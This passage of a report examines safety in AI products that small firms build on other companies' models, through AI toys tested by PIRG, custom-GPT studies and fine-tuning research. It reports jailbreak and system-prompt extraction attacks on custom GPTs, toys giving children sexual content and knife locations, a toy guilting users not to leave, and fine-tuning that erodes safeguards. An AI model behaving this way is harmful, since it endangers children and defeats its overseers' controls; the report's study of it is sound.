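# Who Keeps AI Products Safe When Small Firms Build Them on Other Companies' Models

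## Who are the small AI integrators?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other firms can use to build many different products. A few large companies, called model providers, make these models and offer them to others. Many of the products the public knows as "AI", such as study aids, companion apps, talking toys and customer-service bots, come from firms that have never trained a foundation model. These firms rent or download one, then add a purpose, an interface and a brand. A small integrator is a small firm that builds products this way and has no dedicated safety staff.

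A product built on another company's model has at least two makers. The integrator knows the product and its customers but has little idea what went into the model, and the provider that made the model may not know the product exists.

### One homework question, there and back

One invented example is a firm of two programmers and a former maths teacher that sells a homework tutor for children aged eleven to fourteen. The tutor is an iPhone app that costs a few dollars a month and runs on a large provider's model. A twelve-year-old girl might ask it a question about fractions.

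Her phone sends the question to a server that the firm rents. The firm can see whatever it has chosen to collect: the question, the account, the age her parents entered, and last week's conversations. The provider has seen nothing yet. Apple runs the marketplace, the app store or online retailer through which a small firm reaches its customers. Apple reviewed the app before it went on sale, but the conversation does not pass through it.

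The firm's server now puts the system prompt in front of the girl's question. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the firm wrote and the girl never sees. In it, the firm instructs the model to be patient, give hints before answers, stick to schoolwork, and send her to an adult if she mentions being hurt. Much of what makes the product a tutor is in this text. The firm can change it at any time, and because it is on the server and not in the app, nobody at Apple has to see the new version.

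The product then sends the whole bundle to the provider through an API, the programming interface for requests to a model on the provider's computers. The provider can, in principle, read both the system prompt and the question and link them to the firm's account. It cannot tell that the user is twelve unless something in the text reveals it. It can filter the traffic, and it can suspend the firm for breaking the usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may build. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop, treats these direct controls as the key difference between models behind an API and models that anyone can download.

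How the model replies, including what it declines to discuss, depends largely on training that the provider controls. The firm cannot inspect the model's internals. The provider can also replace the model with a newer version, which may behave differently under the same system prompt.

The reply passes back through the firm's server, where the firm has a last chance to check it before the girl reads it. The firm might filter the reply, log it for the teacher to read on Fridays, or do nothing. If the explanation is wrong or harmful, her parents will complain to the firm or in an App Store review, and the provider may never hear about it.

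Now suppose the teacher wants the tutor to explain things more like she does. The firm can pay to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own data, here a few thousand of her old worked solutions to fraction exercises. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened models' safety training, whether people downloaded the models or reached them through an API. Nothing in the worked solutions would prompt the teacher to test whether that had happened to her tutor.

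The firm could also run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use without the provider's involvement, instead of using the API. The question then follows the same route but skips the provider, so no outside company filters the traffic and the provider has no account to suspend. The provider can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, though Partnership on AI expects such licences to be hard to enforce. A company that hosts the model for the firm could still set its own conditions.

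Williams and colleagues call this arrangement "distributed responsibility." A firm with partial knowledge of a model may not spot its risks, and a provider cannot foresee everything its customers will do. Somebody therefore has to test the finished tutor, including its system prompt, and in a three-person firm one of the three has to find time to do it. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing finished applications, presents such tests as a complement to the provider's own.

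### How many there are

There seems to be no current public count of the firms that build on model APIs, or of custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and can share. Both numbers have to be estimated from rough proxies.

Williams and colleagues put the number of "downstream developers" in the thousands. They define these as developers who modify a model, which leaves out firms that use one unchanged. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers use and adapt OpenAI's models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Hugging Face, a site where people share downloadable models, reportedly hosted over 900,000, many of them apparently altered copies of existing ones. These figures are old by the standards of the field, and they don't count small integrators separately, since they include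 multinationals and academics as well as start-ups.

App store figures are more recent, but they cover far more than AI. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Apple's App Store gained about 600,000 new apps in 2025, up 30% on 2024, and almost 560,000 more in the first half of 2026. The old record for a full year was 890,000, in 2016. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*, which takes the estimates from a New York Times report of July 2026, adds that downloads rose by only 3% in 2025 and 2% so far in 2026.

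Sensor Tower's figures cover all apps, including puzzle games and loyalty cards as well as chatbots. TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience who have AI tools write the app for them, and an app written by AI does not necessarily use AI itself. The figures are still relevant because launching a product now takes very few people, while total downloads have barely grown. The typical new app therefore probably earns little that could pay for safety testing.

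*App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026), by the app maker Obelisk Club, gives a narrower count. Obelisk Club examined 178,637 apps that had entered the App Store's top charts since 9 October 2026. Of these, 17,456 (9.8%) mention AI or a related term in their name or the start of their description. Among graphics and design apps, the share is 43%. An app that mentions AI may not call a foundation model, some apps surely call one without mentioning it, and obscure apps never reach the charts. If new apps mention AI at the same 9.8% rate, which is a guess, the App Store gained roughly 110,000 apps that mention AI in the eighteen months to June 2026. Obelisk Club also found that a fifth of the charting apps had gone a year or more without an update. Some of these apps may have no one maintaining them when a provider changes the underlying model.

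Small integrators probably offer tens of thousands of AI products, perhaps many more, which is too many for a public authority to examine one by one.

### What a small firm can manage by itself

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how companies handle this work. It reviews 161 interview, survey and workshop studies from 2019 to August 2025, and its definition of "responsible AI" includes safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. Even large companies struggle with this work. More than 120 of the studies report that employers rank it below building and shipping the product, and the staff who do it describe severe understaffing and deadlines that allow only surface-level checks.

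Such work is harder for start-ups, because the pressure to survive leaves little room for it and they have no dedicated team to pass a problem to. Deng and colleagues cite only six of their 161 studies for this comparison, and the one they describe in most detail dates from 2021, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is unsurprising.

Practitioners who work on conversational products told researchers that existing toolkits are poor at catching invented facts, emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone. These are roughly the problems a parent would worry about in a children's tutor. Hiring outside experts is expensive. Regulation helps staff get funding because they can point to a legal risk, but Deng and colleagues find that this argument works especially well in companies that already have legal and compliance departments, which our three-person firm lacks.

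*Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) reports interviews with 17 people, most of them at start-ups and small companies, some with fewer than fifteen employees. The interviews predate today's chatbots, and several of the firms were training modest models of their own. Eleven of the 17 voiced concern about releasing a biased model, so indifference alone does not explain the firms' difficulties. Often the problem was a lack of money. At one pet-care start-up, performance dropped unpredictably each time the team retrained its model. Large companies commonly deal with this by training several versions and keeping the best, which the start-up could not afford to do.

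Five interviewees relied on the person receiving the model's output to notice and overrule its mistakes. Hopkins and Booth call this troubling, because people tend to defer to a model's output even where they would have done better alone. The problem is worse with the homework tutor, whose user is a twelve-year-old asking because she does not know the answer.

The same interviews describe problems with relying on another company's model. Two language-learning start-ups considered paying for Google Translate's API but found it too expensive. Price is less of a barrier now, since small firms ordinarily begin by renting a model. A property company stopped using other companies' models because its staff could not inspect them when something broke, and undocumented API changes often introduced errors into its data. Its complaints are probably still relevant, since Deng and colleagues point to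 studies from 2023 and 2024 in which designers and policy staff found generative AI more opaque than earlier systems.

### Who else could do the checking

If the firm cannot do enough by itself, somebody else has to do the checking or make the firm do it. There are five candidates. The model provider can monitor compliance with its usage policy and cut off customers who break it. The marketplace can refuse a product or remove it. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, can make firms careful in advance, provided they have something to lose. A certification mark, a label showing that a product or firm has met a stated standard, can help parents choose the safer tutor. A technical standard can specify which tests to run, so that a three-person firm does not have to invent them.

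Providers and marketplaces are gatekeepers, the legal term for private companies that can stop another firm's misconduct by refusing it access or service. Marks and standards serve this function only when a store, a provider or a law requires them. The theory goes back to *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), which examines when the law should penalise people for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. Its examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

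Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to the internet and lists Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
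4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also weighed the cost to innocent third parties.

The tutor firm fits the first condition fairly well where a product can do serious harm. It owns little besides some laptops, so it is close to judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does little to deter it. Unlike Kraakman's fraudsters, its founders mean well. Partnership on AI distinguishes deliberate misuse from reckless use by people who are misguided or uninformed. A penalty does little to deter a mistake that people don't know they are making, but a gatekeeper can still stop it.

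It is less clear whether gatekeepers have enough reason to act unprompted. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. But a provider that charges per request and a store that takes a cut of subscriptions both earn money from the tutor whether or not it is safe, though they also have reputations to protect.

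The third condition looks hardest to meet. If one provider cuts the firm off, the firm can switch to a rival or download an open-weight model, and if Apple rejects its app, it can sell through a website. Problems are also hard to detect, because the provider sees the conversation but doesn't know the child, and Apple sees only the app.

A gatekeeper's role depends largely on how closely it knows the firms it lets in. Zittrain borrows Kraakman's distinction between bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and steer it over time. An accountant can chaperone a handful of clients, but a model provider with many thousands of customers will be a bouncer to nearly all of them.

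The law can also discourage gatekeepers from monitoring their customers. In 1991 an American court cleared the online service CompuServe over an allegedly defamatory newsletter, ruling that it was a passive conduit. In 1995 another court held a competitor, Prodigy, to the stricter standard for publishers because it screened its message boards. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the decision in 1996, but wherever knowledge brings liability, a provider still has a reason not to read its customers' traffic closely.

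Legal scholars disagree about how far to apply the idea. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) holds that such liability is justified only where adding it to the direct liability of firms and individuals deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is very hard to show. *The New Gatekeepers* describes a different approach, in which regulators require large firms to write inspection rights into their contracts and to punish the violations they find. This greatly extends the reach of a regulator with little money, but it risks creating a large area of unaccountable private power. Laidlaw objects that the older theory treats the firms and people subject to gatekeepers only as possible wrongdoers and overlooks their rights. A mistaken suspension could put the homework tutor out of business within days, while the provider would lose one small customer.

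## What happened when small firms put chatbots into toys?

Talking toys are the best-documented case of small firms selling products built on other companies' models. The user may be three years old, and the model often comes from a company that does not allow young children to use its own chatbot. Between November 2025 and December 2026, several of the checks described above were tried on these toys, sometimes more than one on the same toy.

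### The first tests

The US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), an American consumer group, publishes a yearly report on dangerous toys. Most of its forty editions focused on hazards such as choking and lead. For the November 2025 edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with chatbots inside. Kumma was a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, which shipped it from China. Grok was a stuffed rocket from Curio, unrelated to the AI model of the same name. Miko 3 was a small robot on wheels with a screen for a face. The fourth toy, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet long enough to work, so the team fully tested only the other three.

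All three toys ran on commercially available language models. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and its owner could switch models on a web page. The researchers had more trouble identifying the models in the other two. Curio named OpenAI and Perplexity only in its small print, in a list of companies that might receive a child's data, and Miko did not identify the model on its packaging or product page.

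The researchers talked to the toys, setting the user's age to five on those with an age setting, which Kumma lacked. They asked where to find knives, pills, matches and other dangerous things in the house. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, first near the start of a conversation and then in conversations that lasted ten minutes to an hour. They checked privacy features and parental controls, and they tried saying goodbye.

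When asked about dangerous household items, all three toys suggested where to find at least one. Grok deflected most of the questions but suggested a kitchen drawer for plastic bags. Miko 3 gave locations for plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave locations for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and its answer about knives mentioned the kitchen drawer and the knife block before advising the child to ask an adult. When the researchers switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to strike a match, with a warning that matches are for grown-ups.

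Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex and drugs, but they behaved differently in longer conversations. Miko 3 kept almost nothing from one question to the next, so a conversation with it never really built up. Grok stayed within its limits, but Kumma, a toy bear running on GPT-4o, did not. In one session, a researcher moved from the cartoon Peppa Pig to ideas for a date, and then mentioned "kink". The bear listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions, it went into explicit detail and introduced sexual themes the researcher had not raised, including role play between a teacher and a student.

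OpenAI had publicly acknowledged this weakness three months earlier, in an August 2025 statement that Murray and colleagues quote. It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. A toymaker with no safety staff could miss this problem, because a founder who asks the bear a few rude questions before launch will probably get reassuring answers, even though a child who likes the bear may talk to it all afternoon.

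The tests show what Kumma could be led to talk about, but not how often a child would hear it. The toys gave different answers to the same question on different tries, and Murray and colleagues present the answers they report as a sample. They also concede that a child is unlikely to bring up kink. But a four-year-old could easily ask the question about knives.

### Suspension, audit and return

*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article from December 2025, reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published, and that FoloToy stopped selling Kumma. OpenAI said FoloToy had violated its policies but did not disclose the terms of the suspension. Its usage policy already required customers to "keep minors safe", and it had told PIRG before publication that it monitored its services for violations.

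Combs (2025), drawing on PIRG's account, reports that FoloToy ran an internal safety audit and then changed the toy. By 12 December 2025 the bear was on sale again. PIRG retested it and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. About a month passed between publication and the repair.

It left a loose end. In early 2026 FoloToy was still advertising access to an OpenAI model, by now GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, sets out three possible explanations:

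- FoloToy's claim was false. In that case the suspension held, and customers were getting some other model.
- FoloToy had opened a new account under another name. PIRG had just found that OpenAI asked new developers for little more than an email address and a credit card, so this would have been easy. The suspension would then have existed only on paper.
- FoloToy was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which run without an OpenAI account. The suspension would have held but made little difference, and the advertisement would have named the wrong model.

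OpenAI did not give enough detail to settle the matter. Parents have no good way to settle it either, because a teddy bear sounds much the same whichever model it runs on.

### The second year

Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on media and technology, published its own risk assessment of AI toys in January 2026. Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, reports that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children, with content about drugs, sex and risky activities. This proportion is more informative than a list of alarming examples, but it depends on the questions asked, because testers who try to get unsuitable responses will get more of them than a child who wants to talk about dinosaurs.

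PIRG tested chatbot toys again in November 2026, this time seven of them. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma did well this time, cutting off unsuitable conversations even when they ran long, but two other toys did badly.

Alilo markets its Smart AI Bunny for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot. In 2025, in tests that followed its November report, PIRG found that the bunny gave sexually explicit answers. That December, an Alilo spokesperson told NBC News that the company was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later, the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and directed researchers to batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags, and PIRG concluded that any fixes Alilo had made were not enough.

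The other was the AI Panda from GoLabs, a $120 stuffed toy. It listed ten places to find knives around the house, explained how to light a match and gave sexually explicit answers. The filters on both the panda and the bunny became less reliable as the conversation went on, the same fault PIRG had found in Kumma a year earlier. The fault was public knowledge by then, and anyone selling a talking toy could have tested for it in an afternoon.

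Miko 3 also changed in smaller ways. It was less likely to protest when researchers ended a conversation. In 2025 it had told one of them that it would feel "very sad" if they left. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the toy's chatbot could also be switched off entirely. A robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher while in a mode that Ropet claims prevents new photos.

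Like PIRG, news organizations tested AI toys. NBC News got a plush cat from Contixo to describe historical atrocities, including gang rape and executions, in graphic detail (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). A BBC investigation found that an AI teddy sold in Britain for three-year-olds had mentioned self-harm in a reply without being prompted.

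FoloToy and Alilo had both received bad publicity and promised to look into the problem. A year later, FoloToy's fix was still working and Alilo's was not. The reason is unclear. FoloToy had officially lost its model provider, which must have given it a strong reason to fix the problem, but it may also have moved to a newer model that behaved better without any work by FoloToy. PIRG tested finished toys, so its results cannot show whether a good filter or a better model was responsible.

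### What the retailers did

Stores began to act within days of the new report. By 20 November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the products PIRG flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026).

Child-safety campaigners wanted more than that. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, told parents not to buy AI toys, and that Rachel Franz, one of its program directors, called it "ridiculous" to expect young children to avoid the harm themselves. On 23 November 2026, Fairplay and more than 155 other groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, asking them to suspend sales of chatbot toys marketed to under-16s, or likely to be used by them, until independent testing showed the toys to be safe. They also wanted the companies to warn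 families who had already bought one and to offer refunds.

The coalition had counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but showed an age setting of 16 to 18. One listing offered a plush bunny for three-year-olds that could connect to ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's terms exclude anyone under 13. Amazon could have found these contradictions by reading its own pages, without testing any toys.

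Amazon first replied that it required third-party sellers to comply with applicable laws. Nine days later it had a new policy. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that brands now need Amazon's approval before selling AI toys there, and that Amazon was removing toys from brands without it. An approved brand must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, obtain parental consent where required, and let parents control their child's activity and data.

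Fairplay's list of the affected brands includes Alilo, GoLabs, Contixo, Ropet, Curio and Miko. Miko's inclusion is surprising because, as the company points out, PIRG's 2026 report named it as the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. Amazon has so far treated the best performer in the tests the same way as the worst, removing Miko's toys along with the bunny and the panda. Miko may be among the first brands to win approval.

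It is also unclear how Amazon will judge whether a toy's conversation is suitable. A seller can document its privacy policy and parental controls, but the faults in Kumma, the bunny and the panda showed most clearly after long conversations. Franz has asked Amazon to make the approval process transparent and to involve child development experts. She also told Giella that a few AI toys had "slipped through the cracks".

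Other stores set their own rules. Walmart says it blocks children's AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements. eBay had not followed Amazon by early December. A toymaker can also sell without any of these stores. FoloToy was selling Kumma from its own website when PIRG first bought the toy.

### Two states ban the toys

California's legislature had already gone further than any store by passing Senate Bill 867, which became law in September 2026. The law bans making, selling or trading any toy that contains a companion chatbot, offering one to stores, or holding one with intent to sell it. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) summarises the definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses much as a person would, adapts its answers to the user and can keep up a relationship across conversations. The ban runs from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031.

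An earlier version of California's SB 867 covered toys for anyone under 18. The version that passed covers toys for children under 16 (Kantra, *California moves to ban AI chatbot toys for kids under 16*, 2026). The Assembly voted 74 to 1 for the bill (LegiScan, *CA SB867*, 2026). The February version allowed civil lawsuits for injunctions, actual or statutory damages, and legal fees (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 867*, 2026). Amazon has said it will not sell the toys in California once the law applies (KQED, *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

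New York's governor signed a similar law on 24 November 2026. It takes effect on 22 February 2027 and imposes a five-year ban on making, distributing and selling certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. The bill also called for a task force from four state bodies, including the Office of Mental Health and the attorney general's office, to study the risks, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*.

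Hinduja (2026), who researches how young people use technology, used Kumma as evidence against these laws in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, written while California's bill was still before the legislature. Hinduja argues that the bear shows scrutiny works, because testers found a fault and named the company, and a safer toy followed within weeks without a ban. Hinduja also argues that a ban would treat a toy with transcripts for parents and working controls the same as a toy with neither, which removes a reason to invest in safety.

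Hinduja also objects that California's toy ban does nothing about chatbots on phones and tablets, which far more children use than chatbot toys. In a national survey that he ran with a colleague, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. The ban would presumably not cover the homework tutor from the previous section either, because it is an app. He also doubts that researchers would learn anything from a pause. A Cambridge team has watched 14 young children play with an AI toy, but nobody can learn from an afternoon in a laboratory how a year with one affects a child, or study a year of ordinary use if the toys are off the market. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) adds that the bill denies children technology that might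 benefit them and discourages investment.

Supporters of the bans reply that companies should not decide whether such products are safe. One advocate, quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026), said that "we cannot rely on corporations" to do so. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's bill in the state senate, describes it as a temporary pause so that experts can study the toys and write protections before the toys do more damage.

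Hinduja was right that public scrutiny led to Kumma being fixed, and the November retest strengthens his example. But Alilo's bunny failed again in the same retest, despite earlier public testing and a promised review, and it had stayed on sale for a year with much the same fault. Hinduja wants enforceable standards as well as publicity, and he expects a company like FoloToy to respond to them as readily as it did to bad press. However, according to Tangermann, no rules yet require guardrails against this kind of talk. Until they do, the practical alternative to a ban is more testing by consumer groups.

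His point about research is harder to answer, though it is somewhat weaker than it looks because California's law covers only making and selling the toys. Families can keep using the ones they already own, and researchers could follow those families if someone funded the work.

### What set off each action

In almost every case, outsiders raised the problem before model providers or stores acted. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG's report. Stores pulled products after PIRG and NBC News had tested them, and Amazon tightened its rules after the coalition's letter, when neither state's ban was yet in force. There is no public sign that a provider's monitoring or a store's own review caught any of these toys first. The state bans followed months of hearings and votes, but publicity played a part there too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis,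 *SB 867* (2026), cites several high-profile cases in which chatbot users came to harm.

This record probably overstates the role of outsiders somewhat, because no journalist would have heard about it if a provider had quietly refused a toymaker or a store had turned down a bad listing. The case also cannot show which pressure mattered most to FoloToy, because the suspension, the headlines and the lost sales all happened at the same time.

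The bigger problem is that testers examine few of the toys. In 2026 PIRG tested seven, and the coalition found more than 50 on one website. Murray and colleagues put the number of AI toy companies in China alone at over 1,500. A firm whose toy nobody has tested at length has faced very little of the pressure that got Kumma fixed.

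## Do failures come from the model or from the firm that builds on it?

When FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma did well in its second year of tests, outsiders could not tell whether the company had written a better filter or switched to a safer model. Most failures of products built on foundation models are also hard to trace to the model or the firm, yet the source determines who can fix the fault most easily. A provider can correct a fault in its model for ten thousand products at once, but only the firm that left its database open to the internet can close it.

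The homework tutor could go wrong in four ways:

- It inherits a behaviour from the model. A pupil asks for a finished essay and gets one, because the model writes essays for anyone who asks.
- The firm changes the behaviour through its system prompt or through fine-tuning. An instruction to "always help" might make the model give in to requests it would otherwise decline.
- The firm makes an ordinary security or privacy mistake, such as leaving pupils' conversations on an unprotected server. Any app with a database can fail like this.
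- The firm uses the model in a setting it was not made for. An answer about alcohol that would suit an adult reaches a child of eleven.

Real failures often come from both the model and the firm that builds on it. Kumma, a teddy bear, inherited its model's weakness in long conversations, and the model was not made for use in a teddy bear.

### Testing custom GPTs against the models underneath

Custom GPTs are useful here because researchers can test the same model with and without the customisation. The builder adds a system prompt, and sometimes reference files or connections to outside services, but does not retrain the model.

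*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) looked for custom GPTs that might break one of three OpenAI rules: no GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, no compromising other people's privacy, and no academic dishonesty. The researchers searched OpenAI's GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework". They found 821 GPTs and completed tests on 782.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the test prompts, using each GPT's title and description. It could write both plain requests for something forbidden and requests disguised as fiction or role play, but the main study used only plain requests, five per GPT. In a trial, three human annotators had agreed well about which replies to plain requests broke the rules. They agreed little more than chance about replies to disguised requests.

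GPT-4o also graded the replies, using a more detailed version of each rule. On 40 replies that a person had labelled, it scored 0.975 on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. A GPT failed if even one reply out of five was bad.

By that standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The overall rate depends heavily on how many of each type the search found, so it is not an estimate for the whole store. A search for "girlfriend" will mostly find GPTs whose builders meant to break the rule.

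The team then put the same prompts to plain GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This worked for 688 of the 782 sets of prompts. The results for GPT-4 were:

| | GPT-4 complied | GPT-4 broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT complied | 292 | 14 |
| Custom GPT broke the rule | 34 | 348 |

In 91% of the cases where a custom GPT failed, plain GPT-4 failed too. GPT-4o gave almost identical results. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most violations come from the model and that customisation tends to amplify them. The amplification looks small by number of failures, 382 for the custom GPTs against 362 for GPT-4. A few faults came from the builders alone. Some romantic GPTs took on an explicit persona or linked to outside services advertising similar chatbots, which the plain models did not do.

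A behaviour that a product inherits from its model is not necessarily a defect in the model, and it may be easier to fix in the product. One popular GPT, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay when asked. OpenAI could train its models to refuse to write essays, but that would annoy everyone with a legitimate reason to want one. The builder could instead instruct the GPT to stick to documents.

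Both models are now old, as GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and from the last custom GPTs on 3 April, and it automatically moves GPTs on retired models to newer ones. The failure rates therefore describe these products before OpenAI replaced their models. The switch also shows how much power a provider has over the behaviour that products inherit, since OpenAI replaced the model in all of them without their builders doing anything.

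### A larger study with a different answer

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, attribute more of the failures to customisation. They randomly sampled about 5% of a list of 349,000 custom GPTs and found that 14,904 of the sample were still reachable. They tried seven kinds of attack on these, using prompts meant to get round safeguards or extract something the GPT should withhold.

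The study reports that more than 95% of the GPTs lacked adequate protection. A role-play prompt worked on 96.5%, about 92% revealed their system prompts, and 91% wrote a phishing email designed to steal login details. These rates seem to be based on fewer GPTs than the headline total suggests. The counts by category add up to 4,648, because the team tested only 200 from each of two large catch-all groups.

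For comparison, the team tried the same prompts on eight uncustomised OpenAI models. Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none wrote the phishing email. Taken at face value, this result means customisation does far more damage than Rodriguez and colleagues found.

The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. It gives one yes-or-no result per model and attack, and most of the eight models were newer than the ones the custom GPTs appeared to run on. An attack that worked on only 6% of the custom GPTs also worked on GPT-4, the closest match, which would suggest that customisation made them safer. The models tested are also dated. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) gave 27 June 2026 as the date GPT-4.5, one of the eight, would leave ChatGPT.

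When the team asked the 21 GPTs that resisted all seven attacks which model they ran on, about half refused to answer and the rest named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The 114 GPTs that failed against every attack named the same two models. Chatbots' answers about themselves are unreliable, but if these are roughly right, the difference in resistance probably came from the builders' own instructions. In that case, a careful builder can do a lot to protect a GPT with a system prompt, though very few did.

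### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

As early as 2023, Qi and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) explains that this is harder to prevent than damage from harmful data because the filters that catch toxic examples have nothing to remove.

More recent measurements mostly agree, but the size of the effect varies a lot. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2 and Mistral, two open-weight models, complied with harmful requests more often after training on school maths problems, on short texts labelled by sentiment, or on computer code. The maths problems closely resemble the worked solutions our teacher would use. In *SafeCOMM* (2025), training on telecommunications data raised Llama-2's score on a test of harmful answers from 5.0% to 36.7%.

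Results for medical models are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medically fine-tuned models with the general models they came from. Safety got worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but improved in UltraMedical, so fine-tuning does not have to make a model less safe. Avoiding the loss does seem to take deliberate effort.

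*DataShield* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It compared the model's internal activity before and after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless requests still produced clearly different patterns afterwards, but the model had become more inclined to comply. This fits the kind of data firms use, such as thousands of examples in which a tutor always answers the question and never refuses.

Some damage is too rare for a small firm to notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code. The rate of misaligned answers, meaning those at odds with the developers' intentions, rose from 0.07% to 0.68%. At that rate, a firm that asked its model a hundred test questions would have about an even chance of seeing no misaligned answers. The paper also describes a case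 where later safety training made a model look fine in chat tests, though it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent.

Much of this evidence comes from open-weight models, and Llama-2 dates from 2023, so newer models may hold up better. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the firm chooses the data but the provider decides how robust the original safety training is. The simplest precaution is to give the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare its answers. A provider that runs the fine-tuning on its own computers could do this for every customer.

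### Privacy faults in ordinary plumbing

Other failures would happen with any model. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,286 custom GPTs that send data to services outside OpenAI. The builder writes a list of fields, such as an email address or a city, and the model fills them in from the conversation and sends them to the outside service.

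The GPTs had 44,102 of these fields between them. An automated classifier labeled about 35% as personal or sensitive data. According to *An In Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystem*, 779 fields were for passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibits such GPTs from collecting. Another 5,083 could capture a user's whole message or conversation.

Carrillo and colleagues then checked the fields against the GPTs' privacy policies. Only 792 GPTs, or 15%, disclosed everything they sent, and 753 of those sent no personal data. The other 39 sent personal data and disclosed all of it. Another 43% disclosed some of the data they sent or used vague wording, and 38% had a policy that was missing, was inaccessible or didn't mention the data. Some builders had linked to Google's privacy policy, or to the text of a law on a Canadian government website. The team collected much of its data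 in April 2024, and software did most of the matching, so individual GPTs may be misclassified, but the overall pattern is too lopsided for that to explain it.

Some of these builders seem to have meant well. One asked for the user's original text and added a note that any names should be blacked out first. The researchers built a similar connection to test this, and the full message arrived with the personal details intact. The builder had assumed that the model or the platform would do the redacting, and neither did. Carrillo and colleagues suggest letting users preview and edit the outgoing data, a feature OpenAI could build once for everybody.

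### The cheapest place to fix a fault

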